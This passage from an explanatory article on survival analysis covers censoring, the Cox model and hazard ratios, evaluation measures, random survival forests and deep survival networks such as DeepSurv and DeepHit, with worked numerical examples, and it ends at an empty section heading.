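# Machine-learning survival models and their opacity to users

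## What does a survival model predict, and how is the Cox model read?

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event happens. The event can be a death, a cancer relapse, the failure of a machine part or a cancelled subscription, but the name comes from early work, much of which concerned deaths. A survival model takes recorded facts about a patient, called features, such as age, tumour size or a blood result at some starting point, and predicts how long that patient is likely to go without the event. Doctors can use these predictions to tell patients what to expect and to decide who needs closer follow-up or harsher treatment.

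The Cox model, a regression that the British statistician David Cox published in 1972, has been the standard survival model for fifty years. Fitting it produces a short list of numbers, one per feature, and a clinician can read each number as a description of how that feature relates to the patient's outlook. Two newer families from machine learning, random survival forests (averages of many decision trees) and deep survival networks (neural networks trained on the same kind of data), produce no such list. These models are opaque in the sense that users can see the inputs and the predictions but often cannot find out why the inputs led to those predictions. How much this opacity matters depends partly on how much a reader can really learn from the Cox model's list.

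### Censoring

Most survival data end before every patient has had the event. Some patients are still alive when the study closes, and others move away and lose contact. Statisticians call these patients censored, which means we know only that they had not had the event when they were last observed. Censored patients can easily be the majority. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, mention a 23-year study of prostate cancer in which roughly 68 to 80 per cent of the men did not die of the disease.

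Ordinary regression needs an outcome for every patient, and a censored patient does not have one. Six invented patients show the difficulty.

| Patient | Years observed | Last known status |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | died |
| B | 2 | moved away, alive |
| C | 3 | died |
| D | 4 | died |
| E | 5 | alive at end of study |
| F | 5 | alive at end of study |

Dropping the three censored patients gives an average survival of 2.7 years, although at least two of the six patients lived past five years. Treating each censored patient's last contact as a death gives 3.3 years, which is still too low because B, E and F all lived longer than the times entered for them. Dropping patients also discards useful information. Chen (2024) points out in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* that people who have not had the event may have features that explain why,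 and a model should learn from those features. Chen also insists on a precise time zero, such as the date of surgery or of admission to intensive care, because without one the years observed do not mean the same thing from patient to patient.

### Survival, hazard and two ways to estimate them

Survival models handle the missing outcomes by predicting a curve, the survival function S(t), which gives the probability that the event has not happened by time t. The curve starts at 1 and never rises. The time at which it crosses one half is the median survival time, which can serve as a single-figure summary.

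The hazard, h(t), is the rate at which the event happens at a given moment among those who have not yet had it. A rate differs from a probability, as an example in *Common mistakes in biostatistics* shows. Six smokers and six non-smokers enter a one-year study. In each group, one person dies and another drops out after six months, so the proportion who die is one in six in both groups. But the smoker dies at six months and the non-smoker at twelve, so the smokers contribute 5 years of observation and the non-smokers 5.5. The death rate is therefore higher for the smokers (0.20 per person-year) than for the non-smokers (0.18).

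Adding up the hazard from time zero to t gives the cumulative hazard, H(t), and the two descriptions convert into each other exactly:

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

A steady hazard of 0.05 a year, for instance, accumulates to 0.25 over five years, and exp(−0.25) is a five-year survival of 0.78.

The standard estimate of S(t) from censored data is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, published in 1958. At each time when someone dies, it takes the share of patients still under observation who came through, and multiplies these shares together. The Nelson-Aalen estimator does the matching job for H(t): at each death it takes the number of deaths divided by the number at risk, and adds these fractions up. For the six patients:

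| Year | At risk | Deaths | Share coming through | Kaplan-Meier S(t) | Nelson-Aalen H(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

Patient B is among the six at risk in year 1 but is no longer counted by year 3, so B contributes two years of survival and nobody has to guess what happened afterwards. The two columns agree only roughly, since exp(−0.75) is 0.47, not 0.42. The gap is due to the small sample and shrinks as the number at risk grows.

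Both estimates assume that B would have fared like the patients who stayed. Lillelund and colleagues distinguish three kinds of censoring. Censoring is random if it has nothing to do with survival, as when a study ends. It is independent if recorded features explain any link between the two. For example, patients with high-grade tumours may drop out more often and die sooner, but within each grade the dropouts resemble those who remain. Most modern survival models assume that censoring is at least independent. Censoring is dependent if a link remains after accounting for those features, for example because patients who feel their health declining stop coming to clinic and no one records it. No one can tell from the data alone whether censoring is dependent.

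### The Cox model and one patient

Kaplan-Meier and Nelson-Aalen curves describe a group. To predict for an individual, a model has to let the curve depend on that person's features, x. The Cox model does it like this:

h(t|x) = h0(t) · exp(b·x)

Here h0(t) is the baseline hazard, the hazard over time for a patient whose features all equal zero. The term b·x is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its coefficient. Because this sum is exponentiated, each feature multiplies the hazard by a fixed factor, called its hazard ratio. For a feature coded 0 or 1 with coefficient b, the hazard ratio is exp(b). Since exp(b·x) does not depend on t, the ratio between two patients' hazards stays constant even as the hazards themselves rise and fall. This is the proportional hazards assumption.

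Cox's method finds the coefficients without knowing the baseline. For each death, it calculates the probability that this patient, out of everyone at risk, would be the one to die. If the four patients at risk have hazards of 3, 2, 1 and 1 times the baseline, and the first one dies, that probability is 3/7, since the baseline cancels out. The fitting procedure picks the coefficients that make the product of these probabilities as large as possible. Predicting a patient's survival also requires an estimate of the baseline, so a published table of hazard ratios is not enough.

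The baseline survival S0(t) and the coefficients b are enough to calculate an individual's survival curve, S(t|x). Multiplying the hazard by a constant multiplies the cumulative hazard by the same constant, so S(t|x) is S0(t) raised to the power exp(b·x) (Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*).

Take an invented cancer model with two features. The reference patient is 70 or younger, has no cancer in the lymph nodes, and has a five-year survival of 0.80. Age over 70 carries a hazard ratio of 1.5 and positive lymph nodes a hazard ratio of 2.0. A patient of 74 with positive nodes has a hazard 1.5 × 2.0 = 3 times the reference, and a five-year survival of 0.80 to the power 3, or 0.51. A clinician can turn this into speech:

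"Out of a hundred people like you, about 51 are alive after five years. Out of a hundred people under 70 with clear nodes, 80 would be. The cancer in your nodes doubles the rate of dying at any given time, and your age raises it by half."

Every number in that statement comes from the fitted model, and the patient can check the arithmetic. The survival percentages do not split into separate contributions from age and nodes as neatly as the hazard does, which matters when explaining black-box models. The statement describes how patients with these features have fared, not what a treatment would change.

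### Where the reading goes wrong

*New Measure Offers Better Way to Estimate Benefit of Therapies* (Levy, 2023) reports a 2019 study in which 47 per cent of researchers misinterpreted the hazard ratio in cancer trials; 40 per cent took it for a reduction in patients' absolute risk of dying by a certain time. The example patient shows how the hazard ratio differs from the change in absolute risk. Positive nodes double the hazard but raise the five-year risk of death from 20 to 36 per cent, or 1.8 times. With both features, the hazard triples and the risk reaches 49 per cent, less than two and a half times the reference.

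The same hazard ratio can also correspond to very different improvements in survival for different patients. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) constructs a hypothetical trial of hormone therapy for breast cancer in which treatment halves the hazard for everyone. Five-year survival improves by 5.8 percentage points among women with no other illness and by 14.9 points among those with another illness. "It doubles the rate" can therefore mislead unless the percentages are given with it, as they are in the clinician's statement above.

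A hazard ratio also depends on which other features are in the model. Suppose a second risk factor is equally common among treated and untreated patients, so it cannot distort the comparison between them. Adding it to the model still shifts the treatment's hazard ratio, which is why statisticians call the hazard ratio noncollapsible. A difference in survival probability does not have this problem, because the difference for the whole group is the average of the differences in its subgroups.

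The cause lies in the words "among those who have not yet had it". In Dumas and Stensrud's trial, the half of the women with another illness have three times the hazard of the rest. They die sooner, and they die faster in the untreated arm, so the untreated survivors gradually become a hardier set of people than the treated survivors. The hazard ratio is exactly 0.5 in each subgroup in every year, yet in the two combined it creeps up to about 0.51 by the fifth year. Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda (2026), in *Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates*, set out a case with an exact formula. Let an unrecorded factor multiply each patient's hazard by an amount that follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance θ, and let r be the true hazard ratio. The ratio visible in the population is then

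r · (1 + θH0(t)) / (1 + rθH0(t))

With r = 2 and θ = 1, this starts at 2, falls to 1.5 when the baseline cumulative hazard H0(t) reaches 0.5, and then approaches 1.

The effect also appears in real data, but it is smaller. Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda reanalysed a randomised trial of 1,116 men with locally advanced prostate cancer, half of whom received an extra 24 months of hormone therapy. The log hazard ratio for treatment was −0.173 when treatment was the only variable in the Cox model, and −0.216 after they added tumour grade, tumour stage, the blood marker PSA and age. The hazard ratio therefore fell from 0.84 to 0.81, a change of about half a standard error.

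Researchers disagree about whether this is a concern. Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, simulated trials in which half the patients carried an unrecorded risk factor. When the factor doubled the hazard, the estimated log hazard ratio for treatment was 2.4 per cent too small. It was 18 per cent too small when the factor multiplied the hazard by five, and 49 per cent too small when it multiplied the hazard by fifteen, an effect epidemiologists almost never find. In the harshest setting simulated by Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda, the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only 59 per cent of the time. But in that setting, patients two standard deviations above the average on the omitted factor had about 55 times the hazard of those two below, so the two sets of results are compatible.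 For ordinary risk factors the distortion looks modest. Still, "cancer in the nodes doubles the rate" is short for "doubles it among patients of the same age group", and a model that also included tumour grade could give a different factor without either model being wrong.

Hazards are sometimes far from proportional. In a study of more than 40,000 dialysis patients that Abrahamowicz and colleagues describe, those who received a kidney transplant had 2.8 times the hazard of death in the first weeks and 0.3 times the hazard after a year or more. A single constant ratio would hide from a transplant candidate that the procedure raises the risk of death at first and lowers it later. Proportionality can also fail in cancer immunotherapy trials. In KEYNOTE-604, a trial of the drug pembrolizumab in small-cell lung cancer discussed in *Pitfall in the Design and Analysis of Comparative Oncology Trials*,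 the curves for time without progression were intertwined for the first four months. The trial reported a hazard ratio of 0.75, though the median times in the two arms were 4.3 and 4.5 months. Across seven immunotherapy trials in the same disease, *Roles of Restricted Mean Survival Time and Restricted Mean Time Lost* found that proportionality failed in four for progression-free survival, but in only one for overall survival.

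The proportional hazards assumption rarely holds exactly. *Effect modification and non-collapsibility leads to conflicting treatment decisions* (2024) shows that if hazards are proportional once a relevant feature is in the model, they cannot be proportional in the population as a whole, and no model includes every relevant feature. Analysts can let a coefficient vary with time, but they then have to report a curve instead of one number. Dumas and Stensrud prefer to report survival probabilities at stated times, which have none of these defects. Forests and many deep networks can also estimate those probabilities. The Cox model is distinctive because it also provides the other half of the clinician's statement, the part about nodes and age, which needs the most care.

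### Measuring how good the predictions are

Three measures recur in comparisons between survival models, and they answer different questions.

The concordance index measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the patient with the higher predicted risk has the event first. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. A pair is comparable only if we can tell from the data who had the event first. Among the six patients above, A's death gives five comparable pairs, C's gives three and D's gives two. B and C are not comparable because B left before C died. Suppose a model gives A to F risk scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. It ranks A correctly against all five others and D correctly against E and F, but it wrongly ranks C below D and E. The model ranks eight of the ten pairs correctly, so its concordance index is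 0.8.

The concordance index measures only how well a model ranks survival times. Lillelund and colleagues note that a model that predicts every survival time at twice its true length scores as well as one that gets the times right, because it still puts every pair in the correct order.

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 70 per cent chance of surviving the next year and only 50 of them do, it is badly calibrated, even if it ranks patients well. A patient who hears "51 out of a hundred" is relying on the model to be well calibrated.

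The Brier score responds to both qualities. It is the squared difference between the predicted probability of survival to a chosen time and the actual outcome (1 for alive, 0 for dead), averaged over patients. Lower scores are better. The example patient's prediction of 0.51 scores 0.24 if she is alive at five years and 0.26 if she is not. The reference patient's more confident prediction of 0.80 scores 0.04 or 0.64. Predicting 0.5 for everyone gives a score of 0.25. To allow for censoring, analysts usually give extra weight to patients whose outcome they know. If half of similar patients would have dropped out by then, each one who remains counts twice. Averaging the score over the whole follow-up gives the integrated Brier score.

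Researchers rely heavily on the first of these. Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 survival papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72 per cent used measures that did not fit their stated aim, or left their assumptions about censoring unstated or uncorrected. They also ran a simulation in which they knew every true event time. As they made censoring more strongly dependent on survival, a Cox model's true concordance index fell from 0.634 to 0.609 and its true integrated Brier score worsened from 0.090 to 0.245. The usual estimates, computed from the censored data, diverged from these true values and could even improve as the predictions got worse.

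## How does a random survival forest produce a prediction?

A random survival forest predicts a patient's survival from what happened to similar patients in the past. It does this with hundreds of decision trees, whereas the Cox model uses a formula to link the features to the hazard. Each tree sorts patients into small groups, called leaves, through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the tumour is larger than 30 millimetres. A new patient lands in one leaf of every tree, and the prediction is the average of the cumulative hazards in those leaves. Ishwaran, Kogalur and colleagues developed the method in *Random Survival Forests* (2008) by extending Leo Breiman's random forest (2001) to censored data.

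### Growing a tree

Each tree starts from its own bootstrap sample. The algorithm draws patients from the dataset at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the dataset. Some patients enter the sample more than once. About 37 per cent never enter, because the chance of missing a given patient in n draws is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 1/e. The algorithm later uses these "out-of-bag" patients to test the forest.

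Each tree starts with its whole sample in a single group, or node. The algorithm picks a few features at random, commonly the square root of the number available, and looks for the cut point on any of them that best separates patients who died early from those who lived longer. It splits the node there and repeats the search in each new node with new random features. If every feature were available at every split, most trees would split first on the same strong predictor and make similar errors. Choosing features at random makes the errors less alike, so more of them cancel when the trees' predictions are averaged, as Ishwaran and Lu (2018) explain in an overview also titled *Random Survival Forests*.

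The usual measure of separation is the log-rank statistic, which statisticians otherwise use to compare two arms of a trial. At each time when someone in the node dies, let Y be the number of patients at risk and d the number of deaths, and let Y_L and d_L be the same counts in the proposed left half. If both halves had the same hazard, the left half would have Y_L · d/Y of the deaths on average. The statistic adds up the differences between actual and expected deaths and divides by their standard deviation:

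L = Σ (d_L − Y_L · d/Y) / √V

V = Σ (Y_L/Y) · (1 − Y_L/Y) · d · (Y − d)/(Y − 1)

The best split is the one with the largest L, ignoring its sign. Suppose that, of the six patients in the previous section's survival table, A, B and C have tumours larger than 30 millimetres.

| Year of death | At risk | At risk with large tumours | Expected deaths among them | Actual deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
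| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patients with large tumours had 2 deaths where 0.75 were expected. The difference of 1.25, divided by a standard deviation of 0.66, gives L = 1.89. Suppose also that A, D and E are over 70. Splitting on age gives 2 deaths against 1.67 expected, and L is only 0.39, so the algorithm would split on tumour size. Trying every cut point takes a long time on a large dataset, and Ishwaran and Lu describe a common shortcut of trying only a few randomly chosen cut points per feature.

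Splitting stops when another split would leave a node with too few deaths. Ishwaran and colleagues set a minimum number of distinct death times per leaf, while later software often sets a minimum number of patients. If a patient is missing a value for a feature, the Ishwaran algorithm fills it in with a value drawn at random from other patients in the same node.

### From three leaves to a survival curve

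Suppose a forest has only three trees, and a new patient's features lead to one leaf in each. The first leaf holds ten patients from the bootstrap sample. One dies in year 1, one drops out in year 2 and one dies in year 3. The other seven are still alive when their follow-up ends, some time after year 3. Ten patients were at risk at the first death and eight at the second, so the Nelson-Aalen estimate is

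H(3) = 1/10 + 1/8 = 0.225

The leaves in the other two trees give 0.45 and 0.15. The forest's cumulative hazard is the average of the three values, 0.275, and the predicted three-year survival is exp(−0.275), or about 0.76. Repeating the calculation at every death time gives the whole survival curve.

Programs differ in the last step, so they can give the same patient slightly different figures from identical trees. *A weighted random survival forest* (Utkin, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2019) converts the averaged hazard into survival, as above. Ishwaran and Lu instead compute a Kaplan-Meier curve in each leaf and average the curves. In the first leaf, the Kaplan-Meier estimate of three-year survival is 9/10 × 7/8 = 0.79, while converting the hazard gives exp(−0.225) = 0.80.

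A single leaf gives an imprecise estimate. The first leaf's 0.225 is based on two deaths among ten patients, and its standard error is about 0.16. Averaging over many trees makes the estimate more stable, but the standard forest does not produce a confidence interval, as Graf (2025) notes. A patient who is told "76 out of a hundred" therefore does not learn how far off that number might be.

Out-of-bag patients make it possible to test the forest's accuracy without a separate dataset. In a forest of 1,000 trees, each patient is out-of-bag for about 370. Averaging the predictions of only those trees gives a prediction that does not use the patient's own outcome. Ishwaran and colleagues compute the concordance index from these averaged predictions and report one minus that index as the forest's error.

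### Ensemble mortality

Computing a concordance index requires a single risk score for each patient rather than a survival curve. If two patients' curves cross, the order of their risk depends on the time chosen. Ishwaran and colleagues derive a score from a property of the Nelson-Aalen estimator called conservation of events. This property means that the cumulative hazards of all patients in a leaf, each taken at the time when that patient's observation ended, sum to the number of deaths in the leaf.

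For example, in the first leaf, the patient who died in year 1 and the one who dropped out in year 2 each contribute H = 0.1. The patient who died in year 3 and the seven who lived on each contribute 0.225. The total is 2 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.225 = 2, which equals the number of deaths in the leaf. The cumulative hazard can therefore be read as an expected number of deaths.

To compute a patient's ensemble mortality, the forest evaluates that patient's predicted cumulative hazard at the observed time of each patient in the dataset and adds up the results. Ishwaran and colleagues interpret the sum as the number of deaths one would expect if everyone in the dataset were like that patient.

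That interpretation is only approximate. If a dataset held 500 people with exactly three years of observation each, the example patient's ensemble mortality would be 500 × 0.275 = 137.5. But if 500 people had a three-year survival of 0.76, about 120 would die, because a person stops accumulating hazard at death. The score also grows with the size of the dataset and the length of follow-up, so it can rank patients within one forest but means little outside it.

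scikit-survival's *Using Random Survival Forests*, a tutorial for a Python software library, gives a real example. It trains 1,000 trees on three quarters of a dataset of 686 women with breast cancer, to predict the time until recurrence or death. Three of the remaining women, each with one positive lymph node, receive risk scores between 76 and 103. Three others, with 26, 30 and 36 positive nodes, score 171, 171 and 149. The woman with the most positive nodes has the lowest score of those three, and nothing in the output explains why.

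### Thresholds, interactions and effects that change over time

Because a plain Cox model gives each feature one fixed hazard ratio, risk can only rise or only fall as the feature increases. An analyst can add curved terms and combinations of features but must choose which ones, whereas a tree does not require those choices. A split at a body mass index of 25 creates a threshold, and a second split further along the range lets the risk change direction. Interactions arise when the tree splits only one branch on a feature. For example, if it first splits patients by lymph node status and then splits only the node-positive patients by age, age affects the prediction only for those patients.

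Ishwaran and colleagues demonstrated both on 15,586 patients who had coronary bypass surgery at the Cleveland Clinic. Predicted five-year survival rose with body mass index up to about 25 and then declined. The low survival of thin patients depended heavily on kidney function, and in patients with healthy kidneys the curve was much straighter. They suggested that kidney disease, rather than low weight itself, caused the poor survival of thin patients. The forest's predictions fit that explanation but cannot establish it, because they describe only associations.

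A survival forest can represent effects that change over time because each leaf has its own hazard curve, and the curves of two leaves may cross. Papers that recommend survival forests often say that the method therefore deals with non-proportional hazards automatically, which Korepanova, Seibold and colleagues (2019) call overoptimistic in *Survival Forests under Test*. The splits decide which patients share a leaf, and log-rank splitting works best when hazards are proportional. In the formula above, a feature that raises the death rate in the first weeks and lowers it later, as the kidney transplants in the previous section did, contributes positive terms early and negative terms late. These partly cancel, so the algorithm may pass over a feature that matters a great deal. Korepanova and colleagues propose a split statistic that responds to any change in the shape of the curve.

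A related problem is that a forest grown to separate survival times may not separate the patients who will be cured from those who will not. *Cure-Fraction Random Survival Forests* (Ramos, Osses and Sinha, 2026) illustrates this with 1,600 simulated patients. One feature affected only whether patients were cured, and another affected only how soon the uncured ones died. Log-rank splitting selected the feature for timing. The two resulting groups had clearly different survival curves, but their true probabilities of cure differed by only 0.002. A rule that compared survival late in follow-up selected the other feature, and the true probabilities of cure then differed by 0.214. The illustration used a single split, and a full forest would make many more.

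Despite these weaknesses, the forest keeps its advantage over a Cox model that omits the relevant terms. *Random Jump Forests* (Bladt and Lemvig, 2026) extends the forest to patients who move between several states, such as remission, relapse and death, and keeps a form of log-rank splitting. In the paper's simulations, which included threshold interactions and non-proportional hazards, the forest predicted much better than misspecified models and nearly as well as correctly specified ones.

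Censoring can also mislead the splits. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Consistency of survival tree and forest models*, simulated a node of 1,000 patients with three features, of which the first had the strongest effect on survival. When dropout was unrelated to the features, log-rank splitting chose the first feature 97.8 per cent of the time. When dropout depended on the second feature, which was correlated with the first, that share fell to 28.1 per cent, and the algorithm mostly chose the weaker third feature instead. The recorded features fully explained the censoring, so it was independent in the sense of the previous section. But a split uses only one feature at a time, so dropout and survival are still linked within each half. Cui and colleagues correct for this by estimating each patient's chance of dropping out and reweighting the comparison.

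### Does the forest converge on the right answer?

An estimator is consistent if its predictions get arbitrarily close to the truth as the number of patients grows. In *Consistency of Random Survival Forests* (2010), Ishwaran and Kogalur gave the first proof that survival forests are consistent, assuming that every feature takes finitely many values. With enough data, the trees can then separate every combination of values, and each leaf estimates survival for patients with the same combination. They argued that the assumption is realistic because a continuous feature can be cut into many categories. They tried this with up to 30 categories per feature on data from 312 patients with liver disease, and the prediction error rose only slowly.

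Bladt and Lemvig, who rely on the same assumption, point out that such a proof does not describe how a forest works with continuous features. The forest uses data from patients aged 61 to help make predictions for patients aged 62, whereas in the proof every value eventually gets its own leaf.

Cui and colleagues allow continuous features, but the resulting guarantees are limited. One of their theorems covers trees that choose features and cut points at random, ignoring the outcomes. If each split falls at the midpoint, the guaranteed error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(d+2)), where n is the number of patients and d the number of features. With the eight features in the breast cancer data, halving that bound would take about a thousand times as many patients. Another theorem covers splits that depend on the outcomes, but it requires irrelevant features to be only weakly correlated with relevant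 ones, and each relevant feature to have a sizeable effect by itself, which rules out two features that matter only in combination. A later paper, *Optimal individualized treatment regimes for survival data with competing risks* (2024), includes a consistency theorem for a variant of the forest, also under several conditions.

Researchers have therefore proved consistency for several simplified forests, but not for the standard algorithm under ordinary clinical conditions. Results on uncertainty are similarly limited. Bladt and Lemvig derive confidence bands for their forest, assuming that features take finitely many values and that a patient's future depends only on their present state. In their tests, the bands came close to the intended coverage in several settings, but could fall short when a leaf pooled patients with different hazards.

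### Related tree ensembles

Conditional inference forests address a bias in how the standard forest chooses features. If a feature has fifty distinct values, the algorithm can try 49 cut points, and one of them may look good by chance, whereas sex has only one cut point. Wright, Dankowski and Ziegler (2016) explain in *Unbiased split variable selection for random survival forests* that log-rank splitting therefore favours features with many possible cut points, even when they are unrelated to survival. A conditional inference forest first tests each candidate feature for an association with survival. If no association is significant, it does not split. Otherwise, it picks the feature with the smallest p-value and then looks for a cut point.

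The default test detects steady upward or downward trends, so it can miss a feature like body mass in the bypass patients, where risk falls and then rises as body mass increases. Wright and colleagues instead find the best cut point for each feature and adjust its p-value for the number of cut points tried.

Conditional inference forests also combine their trees differently. According to the documentation for the R package partykit, its *cforest* function averages the weights each tree assigns to past patients, rather than the trees' predictions. Past patients get more weight if they often share a leaf with the new patient, and none if they never do. The prediction is a single survival curve computed from the weighted patients.

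A standard tree splits on one feature at a time, so it needs many splits to approximate a boundary that depends on age and tumour size together. The trees in an oblique forest can split on a weighted sum of several features. The weights are hard to find because the number of possible splits grows exponentially with the number of features. In *Accelerated and interpretable oblique random survival forests*, Jaeger, Welden and colleagues (2022) take the weights from a Cox model fitted inside each node, and stop the fitting after a single step of the usual procedure. This made their software about 450 times faster than the earlier version, with practically equivalent concordance. Because each split is a small regression, an oblique forest is harder to read than a standard one.

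Boosted survival trees grow in sequence, and each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Jaeger and colleagues describe two versions in XGBoost, a widely used boosting program. The first keeps the Cox formula but replaces the weighted sum b·x with f(x), the sum of the outputs of all the trees:

h(t|x) = h0(t) · exp(f(x))

To grow the next tree, the algorithm compares each patient's outcome (1 for a death, 0 for censoring) with the expected number of deaths for that patient under the current model. If the model starts by treating the six patients alike, the expected numbers are the Nelson-Aalen values from the earlier table. Patient A died and had an expected number of 0.17, a difference of +0.83. Patients E and F survived and had expected numbers of 0.75, a difference of −0.75 each. The algorithm fits the next tree to predict these differences from the patients' features, then adds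 a fraction of the tree's output to f(x). The resulting model can contain thresholds and interactions, but f(x) does not depend on time, so hazards remain proportional.

The second version uses an accelerated-failure-time model, in which features stretch or shrink the time to the event:

log T = f(x) + noise

Here, raising f(x) by 0.69 doubles the predicted survival time. XGBoost does not output survival probabilities from this version as standard, so a clinician who wanted a five-year survival probability would have to calculate it separately.

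Survival support vector machines, which are not tree ensembles, learn a score that puts as many pairs of patients as possible in the right order of survival. They therefore produce a ranking rather than a survival curve.

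## How do deep survival networks produce a prediction?

A neural network turns a patient's features into a prediction through layers of simple calculations. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed curve. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the data. In a deep survival network, the loss must also use the data from censored patients. Chen points readers to an online catalogue of more than 60 such networks. They differ mainly in their output (a risk score, a probability for each year, a smooth curve or a sample of event times) and in the loss used to train them.

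### Networks that output a risk score

The oldest family changes the Cox formula in the same way as boosted trees do, but with the output of a network, g(x), in place of b·x:

h(t|x) = h0(t) · exp(g(x))

David Faraggi and Richard Simon tried this in 1995, with only two or three units between the inputs and the output. A network with one unit is enough to show how the prediction differs from a Cox model's. Age over 70 and positive lymph nodes are each coded as 0 or 1, and the unit computes age + nodes − 1, replacing any negative result with zero. If the output weight is 1.1, then g(x) is 1.1 for a patient over 70 with positive nodes and 0 for everyone else. The 74-year-old in the earlier Cox example would again have exp(1.1) ≈ 3 times the reference hazard, but the 3 is no longer the product of 1.5 for age and 2.0 for nodes. In this network, positive nodes triple the hazard of a patient over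 70 and make no difference to a younger one.

Faraggi and Simon's network did not outperform the Cox model. Katzman, Shaham and colleagues (2018), in *DeepSurv*, revived the idea with larger networks and modern training methods. DeepSurv passes the features through one or more layers and ends in a single unit, whose output is g(x). Its loss is Cox's own criterion, with a logarithm and a minus sign added so that lower is better:

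loss = −(1/D) · Σ [ g(x_i) − log Σ exp(g(x_j)) ] + λ · (sum of squared weights)

The outer sum runs over the D patients who died, and the inner sum over everyone still at risk when patient i died. The last term penalizes large weights, which helps stop the network from fitting noise.

Suppose three patients are at risk, with scores of 1, 0 and 0, and the first patient dies first. The model's probability for that outcome is e/(e + 1 + 1) = 0.58, so this death adds −log 0.58 = 0.55 to the sum. If training raises the first score to 2, the probability rises to 0.79 and the loss from this death falls to 0.24. Censored patients count in the inner sum until they leave, so the network learns from them too. Adding 10 to all three scores would not change these probabilities, so a score is informative only in comparison with other patients' scores.

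In one of Katzman and colleagues' simulations, only two of ten features affected the hazard, which was highest when both were near the middle of their range. The Cox model ranked patients no better than chance, with a concordance index of 0.49, while DeepSurv reached 0.65. When the true log hazard was a weighted sum of the features, both models scored 0.78. DeepSurv can therefore find a curved relationship without an analyst specifying it.

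Deep survival networks use far more parameters than a Cox model to produce a prediction. In a preprint, Katzman, Shaham and colleagues (2016) used a network with two layers of 48 units for a study of survival after heart attacks with five features. That network has about 2,700 weights, whereas a Cox model would have five coefficients.

DeepSurv gives the user a risk score, or a survival curve if someone has estimated the baseline hazard. The user can also compare any two patients' hazards, since their ratio is still constant over time. Changing one feature and running the network again gives a hazard ratio for that feature, but only for that patient. Katzman and colleagues did this with the treatment to recommend one. The output doesn't explain why the ratio might be 3 for one patient and 1 for another. Unlike DeepSurv, additive and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks restrict g(x) to a form that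 people can read.

### Networks that divide time into intervals

The Cox loss compares each patient who dies with everyone still at risk, so a program cannot calculate it one patient at a time, which is a problem when a dataset is too large for the computer's memory. Gensheimer and Narasimhan (2019), in *A scalable discrete-time survival model for neural networks*, avoid this by dividing follow-up into intervals. For each interval, their network outputs the probability that a patient who has reached it will have the event during it.

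Suppose the network outputs hazards of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25 for a patient's first three years. The probability of surviving all three is the product of the yearly survival probabilities, so S(3) = 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.54. The loss treats survival through each year the patient enters as a separate yes-or-no outcome. If the patient survives year 1 and dies in year 2, the loss is −log 0.90 − log 0.20 = 1.71. If the patient instead drops out at the end of year 2, having survived both years, the loss is −log 0.90 − log 0.80 = 0.33. Neither calculation involves any other patient. Because the network sets each year's hazard separately, two patients' hazards need not stay in a fixed ratio, and their survival curves can cross.

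DeepHit, which Changhee Lee and colleagues published in 2018, instead outputs the probability that the event will fall in each interval, counted from time zero. These probabilities add up to 1, with a final interval for everything after the last cut point. The model's loss has two parts. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (Kim, Lai and Zhang, 2026) sets out the first, the likelihood term. For a patient who dies, this term is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability for the interval of death. For a censored patient, it is minus the logarithm of the total probability for all later intervals. If the network predicts probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25 for the first three years and 0.45 for the time beyond, the term is −log 0.20 = 1.61 for a patient who dies in year 2 and −log(0.25 + 0.45) = 0.36 for a patient censored in year 2.

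The second part penalises predictions that rank a pair of patients in the wrong order. When one patient dies, it compares the predicted probability of death by that time, F, with the same figure for another patient who is still alive. The penalty is exp(−(F_died − F_alive)/σ), where σ is a setting the analyst chooses. With σ = 0.1, predictions of 0.30 for the patient who died and 0.50 for the survivor give a penalty of 7.4, while the reverse gives 0.14. Once the two predictions are in the right order, the penalty keeps shrinking as they move further apart. The term can therefore improve the concordance index while making calibration worse.

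Lee and colleagues also designed DeepHit for competing risks, which are events that prevent the event of interest. In kidney transplantation, for example, some patients die while the transplanted kidney (the graft) is still working. If analysts treat those deaths as censoring, they estimate how often grafts would fail if nobody died first, which is higher than the share of patients who will lose a graft. DeepHit gives each type of event its own branch of the network and makes the probabilities for all events and intervals add up to 1. Over three years, a patient might have a 20 per cent chance of losing the graft, a 10 per cent chance of dying with it working, and a 70 per cent chance of neither.

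A patient can understand these figures, and the user gets them without estimating a baseline. But a discrete-time network does not give a single hazard ratio, even for a comparison between two patients. It also does not directly predict survival at times within an interval, so someone who wants survival at 30 months from a network with yearly intervals has to interpolate.

### Effects that change smoothly over time

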